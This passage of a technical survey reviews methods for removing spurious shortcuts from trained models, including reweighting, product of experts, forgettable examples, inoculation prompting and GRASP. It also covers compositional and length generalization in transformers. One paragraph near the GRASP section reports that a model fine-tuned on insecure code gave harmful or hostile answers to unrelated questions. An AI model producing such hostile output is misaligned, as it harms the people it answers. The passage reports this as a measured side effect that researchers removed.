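In group balancing, developers divide the training data into groups and set wᵢ = 1/n, where n is the number of examples in example i's group. Every group then has the same total weight. If the two groups were the MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted for and against the word-overlap rule, each pair that contradicts the rule would have about eight times the weight of a pair that supports it. Group balancing requires a group label for every training example, so developers have to know what the shortcut is.

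Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs the same labels but adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model weights θ that minimise the loss of the worst group,

max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. After each step, the algorithm increases the weight of groups with a high loss. A large network can still bring every group's loss close to zero by memorising the rare examples, without learning a rule that applies to new ones. The original experiments used pretrained image and language networks, so they don't show whether group DRO works from random weights.

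A deliberately weak model can replace the group labels. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, studied biases that come from features the task needs. For example, developers can't delete word overlap, because a model has to compare the words in two sentences to judge entailment. Instead, they train a biased model on only a few such features and use its probability b for the correct label to set each pair's weight, for example wᵢ = 1 − b. A pair with b = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with b = 0.1 gets 0.9. Developers still have to know which features carry the shortcut, but they don't have to sort the examples by hand.

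### Training beside a biased model

In a product of experts, the biased model takes part in training directly. Developers first train it and freeze it. They then train the main model m so that the two together predict the label, by adding their log-probabilities:

log p(y | x) = log b(y | x) + log m(y | x) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the combined probabilities sum to one. At test time they discard b and use m alone. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed a version called DRiFt and worked out how it changes the gradient.

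The size of the update to the main model's score for the correct label is 1 − p(y | x). Suppose the biased model gives a pair with high word overlap a 90% probability of entailment and 5% for each of the other two labels, while the main model still gives every label one third. The combined probabilities are then 90%, 5% and 5%. If the correct label is entailment, the update is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the correct label is contradiction, the update is 0.95, so an exception to the overlap pattern has more than nine times the effect of a typical pair. The update is zero when the biased model is certain and right, and the same as in ordinary training when the biased model has no preference.

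He et al. built three biased models for natural language inference. One was a BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis, one ignored word order, and one used hand-picked features such as shared words and negation. Their accuracies on MNLI were 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, although the most common label accounts for only 35.4% of the pairs. Some of that accuracy comes from useful information rather than shortcuts, because the words in a sentence limit what it can mean. A product of experts therefore also discourages the main model from learning some of that information.

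DRiFt is one of the few methods tested on language models without a pretrained encoder. Besides BERT, He and colleagues applied it to ESIM and a simpler network that ignores word order, both starting from GloVe word vectors. DRiFt did better than ordinary training on the challenge sets but lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, more for the two older networks than for BERT. In another test, the researchers added a feature that gave away the label in training but not in testing. Ordinary training failed badly when most examples contained this feature, while accuracy with DRiFt stayed about the same however common the feature was.

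### Training again on forgotten examples

Developers often don't know which shortcut a model will learn. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for minority examples by watching a model train. They call an example forgettable if the model classifies it correctly at some point and wrongly later, or never gets it right. For a bag-of-words model, 63,390 of MNLI's 392,703 training pairs were forgettable.

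Many of the forgettable examples go against the known shortcuts. Across the whole training set, the two sentences share more words when the label is entailment (an average overlap of 0.33, against 0.22 for other labels). Among the forgettable examples, they share fewer words when the label is entailment (0.26, against 0.30). Negation words appear in 31.5% of all contradictions but only 9.9% of forgettable ones.

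The researchers fine-tuned BERT on all the data for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, rose from 62.9% to 70.5%. Using the same number of random examples in the second round instead raised it to only 63.6%, so the choice of examples mattered.

The first round was also essential. BERT fine-tuned only on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples scored 55.4% on HANS and 68.2% on MNLI. When fine-tuned only on the 17,748 examples that BERT itself had forgotten, it scored 37.9% on HANS, well below chance. Minority examples evidently help a model more after it has learned the task than while it is learning it.

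After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT already assigned higher entailment probabilities to HANS pairs that were entailments than to pairs that were not. But it assigned high probabilities to both, so only a very high threshold could separate the two groups. The second round moved the best threshold to the usual 50%, so part of the improvement came from making better use of a distinction BERT could already make.

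The method needs no description of the shortcut, but choosing the weak model still requires a guess about the bias. Forgettable examples from the bag-of-words model did not improve accuracy on a version of MNLI without the pairs that a model can solve from the hypothesis alone. Using forgettable examples from a model that received only the hypothesis raised accuracy on that version from 76.5% to 78.0%. All the models the researchers made more robust were pretrained.

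### How much these methods help on HANS

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compare their result with published scores for other methods, all using pretrained BERT Base. The learned mixin in the table is a product of experts in which training also sets the biased model's weight for each example. Confidence regularisation makes the main model less confident on examples that are easy for a biased model.

| Method | What developers must know about the bias | MNLI | HANS |
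|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Reweighting | Features that carry the shortcut | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Features that carry the shortcut | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| Learned mixin | Features that carry the shortcut | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| DRiFt | Which part of the input is not enough to solve the task | 84.3 | 67.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | Features that carry the shortcut | 84.3 | 69.1 |
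| Second round on forgettable examples | Which weak model is likely to share the bias | 83.1 | 70.5 |

Differences of a point or two between the methods mean little, because HANS scores vary by about that much between training runs. All the methods improved HANS scores and lowered MNLI scores by at most 1.3 points. But using a better pretrained model improved HANS scores more. In tests by Tu and colleagues, RoBERTa Base with ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on HANS than any debiased BERT Base in the table. The gains from better pretraining and debiasing also add up. A second round of training on forgettable examples raised the HANS score of XLNet Large, another pretrained transformer, from 76.1% to 83.1%.

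On PAWS, the word-order test for paraphrases, the second round raised BERT Base's score from 34.5% to 48.8% and XLNet Large's from 48.4% to 65.2%. Both gains are large, but a model that labeled every pair a non-paraphrase would score higher than both.

### Labelled data from related tasks

Tu and colleagues tried multi-task learning, a remedy that requires no knowledge of the shortcut. One network trains on several labelled datasets at once, with a separate final layer for each. The total loss is the sum of the average losses on the datasets. To improve natural language inference, they combined MNLI with the caption-based inference dataset SNLI and the paraphrase datasets QQP and PAWS. For paraphrase identification, they combined QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

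| Model | Training | HANS | PAWS (Quora) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | One task | 62.5 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT Base | Multi-task | 68.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa Base | One task | 74.1 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa Base | Multi-task | 72.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

Multi-task learning helped both BERT and RoBERTa on PAWS, but on HANS it helped only BERT, not RoBERTa or RoBERTa Large. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining had already enabled it to learn from MNLI's minority examples, so the extra tasks would add little. BERT's gain on HANS was mostly on the lexical-overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the other two kinds of pair rose by less than three points.

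The related tasks seem to have made BERT better at learning from the few counterexamples in QQP, the target dataset. The extra datasets' own counterexamples seem to have contributed little, since leaving HANS out of the paraphrase mix lowered BERT's PAWS score only from 45.9% to 45.3%. Removing 228 non-paraphrases with identical words from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it to 44.3%.

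This is much like the benefit that Tu and colleagues attribute to pretraining, except that here it came from labelled data. However, they started every multi-task experiment with pretrained networks, so they did not test whether related labels could provide the same benefit to a network trained from random weights.

### Retraining the last layer on satellite images

Deep feature reweighting, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, separates learning features from deciding how to use them. Developers train a network as usual, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on held-out examples with equal weight for each group. If h(x) is the vector of frozen features and v the last layer, this second stage minimises

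Σ wᵢ ℓ(v · h(xᵢ), yᵢ), with wᵢ = 1/n,

where n is again the size of the example's group. The method needs group labels only for the held-out data. It also assumes that the network has learned the useful features alongside the spurious ones, because a new last layer cannot create features that are missing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this method with and without pretraining on a dataset of satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some regions of the world have far fewer images than others. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy in its worst region. To do well, a model had to handle later years and avoid biases that hurt performance in regions with few images.

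The baseline was a set of 100 image networks trained from scratch on different amounts of the data. Last-layer retraining gave some effective robustness over this baseline even without pretraining. Pretraining also gave some, and the two together gave more than either alone.

The researchers then looked at which images each method corrected. They counted an image as corrected if, over 64 trials, the baseline usually got it wrong and the new model usually got it right. Pretraining and last-layer retraining corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. This is good evidence that the two methods fix different errors, but it is less clear that one fixes poor extrapolation and the other bias. The held-out images for last-layer retraining came from outside the reference distribution, so that method may also have learned something about the shift.

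A synthetic version of the experiment gave less clear results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that 80% of the training examples had a colour assigned to their class. The test images had random tints and a black border that was absent from the training images. Pretraining and training on randomly tinted images each gave effective robustness when used alone. Combining them produced the highest accuracy on the test images but not the highest effective robustness, and the sets of images that each method corrected overlapped more than in the non-synthetic version. Every test image had both an unfamiliar border and a misleading tint, so fixing one problem was often enough to change the model's answer.

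### Sixty-four portraits

Debiasing can also mean replacing the training data. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut and misclassify many blond men. A pretrained CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset had very little effective robustness over models trained from scratch, as the rule of thumb about pretraining and bias predicts.

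Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a small dataset without the shortcut. They used an image-editing model to change the hair in portraits of women from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, without changing the rest of the picture. Each original and its edited copy had opposite labels, so age, hairstyle and other attributes no longer predicted hair colour. CLIP became accurate and robust after fine-tuning on only 64 of these images, and did better on the worst group than after fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

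Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also gained substantial effective robustness, which shows that the bias can be removed without pretraining. But they needed many more images to approach CLIP's accuracy. They were also worse at generalizing to men, who were absent from the edited dataset, even after accounting for the networks' lower accuracy on women.

The comparison probably overstates how much a model can learn from 64 images. CLIP started as a working classifier because the researchers initialised its last layer using the words "blond" and "non-blond". The networks trained from scratch also had a different architecture. The experiment shows that a small clean dataset can be enough to adapt a model that already recognises hair colour, which is much easier than training a model to recognise it from scratch.

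### Newer methods depend more on pretraining

Language models can now write the counterexamples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first found phrases in SNLI hypotheses that predict the label. "Nobody is", for instance, occurred only in contradictions. GPT-5 mini then made small changes to the premise that reversed the label, without changing the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", adding "inside" to a premise about boys on a trampoline turns an entailment into a contradiction. Two language models checked each new pair, and the pipeline kept only those that both approved.

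The main measure was consistency, the share of original and edited pairs for which a model gets both labels right. A model that reads only the hypothesis scores zero because it gives the same answer to both versions. Further fine-tuning on the original and edited pairs raised the consistency of ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model, from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, with a fresh sample in each epoch, gave the same consistency and kept accuracy at 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the gain may not extend to other shortcuts. Román Jaimes did not test on HANS or train a model from scratch.

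Another approach keeps the biased labels but changes the instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, all reviews that mentioned ambience were rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated lower. The researchers added a sentence describing this shortcut to the training prompts, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". They then tested the model without the sentence, on reviews where the correlation was reversed.

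The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Naming an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well. This is probably because, as in a product of experts, the error is small when the instruction already makes the model predict the biased label, so training does little to build the shortcut into the weights. A correlation of 0.90 supports this: sentences that made the model follow the shortcut more strongly before fine-tuning also protected it better. As a side effect, the fine-tuned model relied on the shortcut more when prompted to do so.

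Wichers and colleagues note that the method requires developers to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. It also requires a model that can follow written instructions before fine-tuning, which a network with random weights cannot do.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, dropped the requirement to know the bias. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. After the first, ordinary round, it finds the direction in which each adapted weight matrix changed most, given by two unit vectors u and v. It discards that round's weights and starts again, this time removing the same direction from every gradient matrix G:

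G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

The pretrained weights keep whatever they already contain along that direction, but fine-tuning can add little to it. The theory assumes that the unwanted trait affects every example in the same way, while the task's effect is spread across many directions. It also assumes that the pretrained model predicts the trait less well than the task, so the trait causes a larger change. If the task caused the largest change, GRASP would remove part of what the model learns about the task.

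In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it politically right-leaning. On unrelated political questions, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 33.6% to 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 39.7% with GRASP. The model's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores are below the model's 1.69 before fine-tuning, so this dataset was a poor source of financial skill.

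GRASP also removed a side effect of training a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, and GRASP reduced this to zero. But Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test shortcuts like word overlap, which predict particular labels rather than running through a whole dataset as a tone or slant does. GRASP would also be hard to use on a network with random weights, because nearly everything in the training data is new to it and there is no reason to expect a spurious trait to stand out.

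### What debiasing can do for a model without pretraining

In logistic regression, the older methods (reweighting, group DRO and product of experts) change how much each training input contributes to the gradient, but not the inputs themselves. The theorem therefore implies that these methods cannot change the component of the starting weights that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. Adding new counterexamples can change part of that component, because they can contain features that the original data lacked.

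For language, the larger obstacle is that a model trained from scratch may have little to rely on besides the shortcut. On MNLI, Tu and colleagues' randomly initialized BERT Base was less than two points more accurate than He and colleagues' biased model that ignored word order. A debiasing method can discourage such a network from using word overlap, but the network must then learn grammar from the remaining evidence, and giving MNLI's few counterexamples ten times the weight does not add new ones.

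Training on more counterexamples can help, as it did for ESIM on HANS and DIIN on PAWS, but both networks started from GloVe vectors and their training examples closely resembled the test examples. None of the debiased models with HANS scores in this section is a transformer trained from random weights, so how well such a model could do with debiasing alone is still unknown.

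## New combinations and longer inputs

A text with a familiar topic, style and vocabulary can still combine words in unfamiliar ways. Someone who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization. They often test it with small artificial datasets so they can control exactly which combinations are in the training data. New combinations are out-of-support shifts, the kind for which pretraining helped most in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' image experiments.

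### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK,

because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The whole language has 13 words and six actions.

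Ordinary networks do well on SCAN when the commands are split randomly between training and test. The best recurrent network in the 2017 study scored 99.8% after training on 80% of the commands, and another reached about 93% after training on 4%. Other splits systematically withhold combinations. In the "add jump" split, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, while the other verbs appear in every kind of command. The model is then tested on commands such as "jump around right twice".

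COGS, from Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, uses more natural sentences and asks for their meaning in a logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Each subscript gives a word's position, counting from zero, so x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ the eating and x₄ the cake. The agent does the eating, the theme is the thing eaten, and the star stands for "the".

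COGS tests 21 kinds of generalization, with 1,000 sentences for each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that 18 of them are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a new place within a known structure. For instance, "hedgehog" is always a subject in the training data, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" appear only in objects during training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but in subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases at least three levels deep, while the training sentences have at most two levels.

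Kim and Linzen trained three networks from scratch on COGS. All three scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the generalization set, and they scored at or near zero on its structural sentences, the ones with new structures. A model that got every lexical sentence right and every structural one wrong would score 85.7%, so a model that scores in the low eighties on COGS may still fail completely on new structures.

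### Pretraining on English, code, translation and proteins

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) compared pretrained models with models of the same architecture trained from scratch. Most of the models were versions of T5, a Google transformer that turns one text into another. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right. The SCAN figure is an average over seven splits.

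| Architecture | Pretraining | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | None | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| T5-base | Mainly English web text | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| T5-base | Text in 101 languages | 56.1 | 83.4 |
| T5-base | Mainly program code | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| T5-base | Protein sequences | 32.5 | 16.1 |
| Marian, 74 million parameters | None | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| Marian | German–French translation | 70.6 | 83.4 |
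| T5-3B, 3 billion parameters | None | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| T5-3B | Mainly English web text | 76.3 | 84.1 |

The German–French result is the most surprising, because both benchmarks are in English and the model's pretraining data contained no English. An earlier explanation for the benefit of pretraining was that the model learns which English words can replace one another. That may still contribute, but it cannot explain why the translation model's score rose from 2.9% to 62.7% on "add jump". Pretraining on translation is also supervised, so a gain of more than 20 points on COGS did not require self-supervision.

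Pretraining on proteins mostly hurt performance. Orhan suggests that the protein models transferred badly because their pretraining vocabulary was small. The comparison is imperfect, since these models had to learn new vectors for all the English tokens during fine-tuning. The effect also depended on model size. A protein model with about 3 billion parameters scored 0% on COGS but 28.9% on SCAN, compared with 3.3% on SCAN for the same architecture trained from scratch.

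T5-base's 51-point gain on COGS probably overstates the value of pretraining, because large models are hard to train from scratch on such small datasets. When all three models were trained without pretraining, the 74-million-parameter model scored about twice as high on COGS as T5-base and four times as high as T5-3B. Orhan also did not search for better training settings.

The SCAN averages also combine very different results. English pretraining raised T5-base from 0% to 93.6% on "add jump" but lowered it from 67.6% to 55.2% on a similar split for "turn left". The code model had a slightly higher average than the English one despite scoring only 5.2% on "add jump".

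### Better training from scratch

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, reached 81% on COGS without pretraining. They started with Kim and Linzen's transformer, which had scored 35%, and changed how long it trained and how it represented words and positions.

Kim and Linzen stopped training once the loss no longer improved on validation sentences, which came from the same source as the training sentences. The models soon got nearly all of these right, but their accuracy on new combinations was still rising when training stopped. Switching off early stopping in the original code, with no other change, raised that accuracy from 35% to 65%. Tu and colleagues saw a similar delay in BERT, whose accuracy on HANS kept rising after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

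A transformer receives each token as the sum of a word vector and a position vector, so if one is much larger, it can obscure the other. The original code multiplied the word vectors by the square root of their dimension. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position vectors by that factor and initialized the word vectors at a size that did not depend on vocabulary size. In their training setup, this gave 80% on COGS, compared with 78% for the original scaling and 62% for no scaling.

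An absolute position encoding records each word's place in the sentence, such as seventh, while a relative encoding records how far apart two words are, which usually matters more for meaning. Switching to relative encodings added only about a point on COGS but made a large difference on longer outputs.

The researchers also used a fixed learning rate and turned off label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions. The final score was stable across random seeds, whereas changing the seed in the original code from 1 to 2 had cut accuracy to 2.5%. But COGS has no separate validation set for new combinations, so they compared settings on the generalization test itself. Some of the improvement may come from tuning to that test.

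Newer pretrained models do little better on COGS. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 81.1% and 82.1%. Their errors often reproduced structures common in the training data. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the finished output instead of each token, raised the best scores to 83.9% and 83.2%.

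Pretrained models have a much larger lead on CFQ, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries. Its hardest splits keep the parts of the questions about equally common in training and testing but make their combinations as different as possible. Across three such splits, every transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch averaged about 20%, so their changes barely helped. Fu and Liu's fine-tuned models averaged 81.1% and 78.7%. The pretrained models were far larger and the studies were five years apart, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Still, the scratch-trained models' success on COGS did not carry over to CFQ.

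### Practising composition

Another way to improve a network without pretraining is to make it practise composition. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call their method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. It trains an ordinary transformer on many small languages instead of one:

1. A program invents a language with random rules. In one such language "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat the previous symbol three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles.
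2. The transformer receives up to 14 translated examples from the language, together with a new phrase to translate.
3. The training algorithm compares the transformer's translation with the right answer and adjusts the weights.
4. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. Memorising what "dax" means is therefore useless, and the network has to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.
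5. After training on 100,000 of these exercises, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on a language it has not seen.

People who took the same test answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The transformer, which had 1.4 million parameters, averaged 92.9% over ten training runs, and its best run scored 100%. The same architecture scored 0% when it was trained on the 14 examples without the practice languages. In 2023, Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, which was new at the time. It scored 58% when the examples ran from shortest to longest and 14% when they were in random order. These two scores don't show how well current models would do.

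For SCAN and COGS, the researchers made the exercises from each benchmark's training data by shuffling the meanings of words. For example, "jump" might mean WALK in one exercise and LOOK in the next. Training on these exercises cut the transformer's error rate on SCAN's "add jump" test to 0.22%, from 99.27% with ordinary training. On the 18 kinds of lexical generalization in COGS, it cut the error rate to 0.87%, from 6.08%.

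These results also help explain the overall COGS scores. A model with a 0.87% error rate on the lexical kinds and no success on the structural ones would score 85.0% on the whole benchmark, slightly above every pretrained model that Orhan tested. With a lexical error rate of 6.08%, it would score 80.5%, almost exactly what Csordás and colleagues achieved. Without any outside text, MLC therefore matched pretraining on new uses of words, although it did need some outside knowledge because the researchers specified which words were nouns, names or verbs before shuffling them.

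MLC had error rates of 100% on SCAN's length split and the three kinds of structural generalization in COGS. These tests require productivity, the ability to build ever longer expressions. The practice exercises came from the training data, so they never required a longer output or a new sentence structure. In the invented languages, where practice was more varied, the transformer was right on 77.8% of phrases that were longer than the examples and needed longer outputs. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC works when a new exercise resembles the practice exercises, even if the particular phrase is new.

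### Which combinations the training data must contain

Variety in the labelled data may matter more than the transformer architecture for handling new structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that COGS has many different words but few rules for building phrases. One rule makes "a cat" from an article and a noun, and another adds a prepositional phrase to make "a cat on a mat". With hundreds of nouns but so few rules for noun phrases, a model gets much more evidence that nouns are interchangeable than that noun phrases are.

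Moisio and colleagues added natural variety to COGS, such as adjectives, plurals and verb tenses. Adding new ways of building noun phrases improved results on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". They also made more than a hundred versions of SCAN with different amounts of variety. Generalization improved with the number of rules for the relevant kind of phrase, and the relationship was about equally strong for new words and new structures.

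Some researchers consider the structural tests unfair. Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fair training set must show each operation applied to every kind of input it will later receive. By that standard, the COGS test on subjects with prepositional phrases is unfair, because the training data contain no such subjects. Jabbar and colleagues (2025) also call this test ill-posed, and report that pretrained models have no trouble with it because they already saw the structure during pretraining. Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that the structural tests are harder than the lexical ones.

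The dispute matters less for deciding whether pretraining is necessary. Pretraining can resolve ambiguities left by the labels, but according to these experiments, more varied labelled data can too.

Training may not need to cover every possible combination. In robot tasks with 64 possible combinations of steps, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained a controller on a quarter of them, chosen so that the relevant pairs of steps still occurred together. It succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at new combinations, while a controller trained on all 64 succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. Controllers trained on smaller sets did poorly, even though those sets included every individual step. The inputs were not ordinary text, so the result may not carry over to language.

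A new combination can also be less new than it looks. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Some models learned to give only the final result, while others learned to write out the result of every step. The test used the same functions in new sequences.

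In one dataset, each function was a random substitution of letters, so almost every sequence of functions computed something different. Models that gave only the final result scored 0% on new sequences, even with just two functions, while models that wrote out every step were nearly perfect. Labels for the intermediate steps were therefore enough for compositional generalization here, without pretraining.

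Another dataset used functions such as sorting letters and keeping only vowels, and different sequences of these functions often had the same effect. Models that gave only the final result now did well on many new sequences, but mainly those equivalent to a sequence in the training data. Their accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and at least 70% when all of them did.

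Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in two pretrained models. One was a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the other was Llama 3 8B, which had to predict the outputs of computer programs. Llama's accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same job, but barely improved on jobs absent from the data. The program experiment is less conclusive because real programs also differ in length and structure.

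Training data coverage still mattered for models that wrote out every step. Their accuracy fell when functions appeared in different positions in training and testing, and when a test sequence had many more or fewer functions than the training sequences.

### Longer outputs on SCAN

SCAN's length split puts every command that needs up to 22 actions in the training set and tests on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network in the 2017 study scored 20.8%. When the researchers supplied the correct number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%, which means many of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

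Pretraining helps little on this split. In Orhan's experiments, pretraining raised T5-base's score from 7.5% to 13.5%, but the much larger pretrained T5-3B reached only 8.3%. Fu and Liu's fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models scored 11.9% and 18.4%. Both reached about 23% after reinforcement learning.

Csordás and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for a transformer trained from scratch, but they allowed outputs of up to 26 actions in the training data. The table shows how accuracy, in per cent, depended on that limit. The last column is for a network that also reuses the same weights in every layer, so it can apply a learned operation at any stage of the computation.

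| Longest output in training | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Relative positions, shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 19 | 31 | 71 |
| 26 | 29 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

Relative positions help because a network with absolute positions tends to learn where training outputs end. But at the standard limit of 22, the best of these networks scored only 20%, slightly above the fine-tuned pretrained models, so the perfect score doesn't show that training from scratch beats pretraining by 80 points.

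The standard split tests new combinations as well as length, because about 80% of its test commands contain combinations that are missing from the shorter training commands. A model that handled length perfectly but failed on all the missing combinations would score about 20%. Raising the training length limit to 26 or 27 adds many of those combinations to the training data.

### A theory of length generalization

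Whether a transformer can handle inputs longer than any in training depends partly on the task. A 2025 theory by Huang, Yang and colleagues predicts which tasks allow this length generalization, using a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count how many tokens so far meet some condition, and add or compare these counts. For instance, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both letters and comparing the totals, and the same program works for strings of any length. An extended version, C-RASP[pos], adds a few operations on positions, such as looking at a neighbouring token.

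The theory guarantees length generalization for any task that has a C-RASP[pos] program, but only for an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly and favours simple solutions (*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, 2026). This guarantee covers transformers with absolute position encodings. For transformers without position encodings, the guarantee covers tasks that have a plain C-RASP program. No theorem shows that transformers must fail to generalize on tasks without a program, but experiments suggest that they do. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if the task had a C-RASP program, and became steadily less accurate if it did not.

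Even when a program exists, the training strings may have to be impractically long. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the required length for every C-RASP task. For a simpler class of transformers with limited numerical precision, the required length can grow exponentially with the task's complexity. The paper notes that transformers have in practice generalized from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but that accuracy always falls eventually. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a milder, polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form that shortens repetition.

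### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

Most tests of this theory used small transformers trained from scratch, so they left open whether pretraining on a huge corpus could remove the limits. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* with two simple operations, retrieving a token and copying a string.

In a retrieval task, the model receives a string and a query token, and must return the token immediately to the left or right of the query in the string. If the string is "k d r a" and the query is "d", the left neighbour is "k" and the right neighbour is "r". If "d" occurs more than once, the task specifies whether to use its first or last occurrence. In a copying task, the model repeats a string forwards or backwards, and the string may contain repeated tokens.

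In theory, the difficulty of these tasks depends on repetition, while direction (left or right, forwards or backwards) makes no difference. C-RASP[pos] programs exist for retrieval when the query occurs once, for retrieval from its first occurrence, and for copying strings without repeats. None exist for retrieval from the last occurrence or for copying strings with repeats. A program can recognise a first occurrence because the count of earlier copies is zero, but it has no equivalent test for the last one.

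Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, with five worked examples in each prompt. Every model was better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The gap between directions remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the wording of the instructions did not cause it.

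The researchers traced this asymmetry to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve what followed it, which is often useful for predicting the next word. Anti-induction heads, which retrieve what came before the earlier copy, were weaker in the pretrained models. Disabling induction heads ruined forward copying but had little effect on backward copying, and disabling anti-induction heads did the reverse.

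Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | C-RASP[pos] program exists | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Perfect |
| Retrieve the neighbour of a token's first occurrence | Yes | Perfect |
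| Retrieve the neighbour of a token's last occurrence | No | Reduced |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect |
| Copy a string with repeated tokens | No | Reduced |

Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right, so this weakness came from pretraining and labelled examples could correct it. Fine-tuning did not remove the limit on length. The models failed on the same tasks that the theory predicts a transformer trained from scratch will fail.

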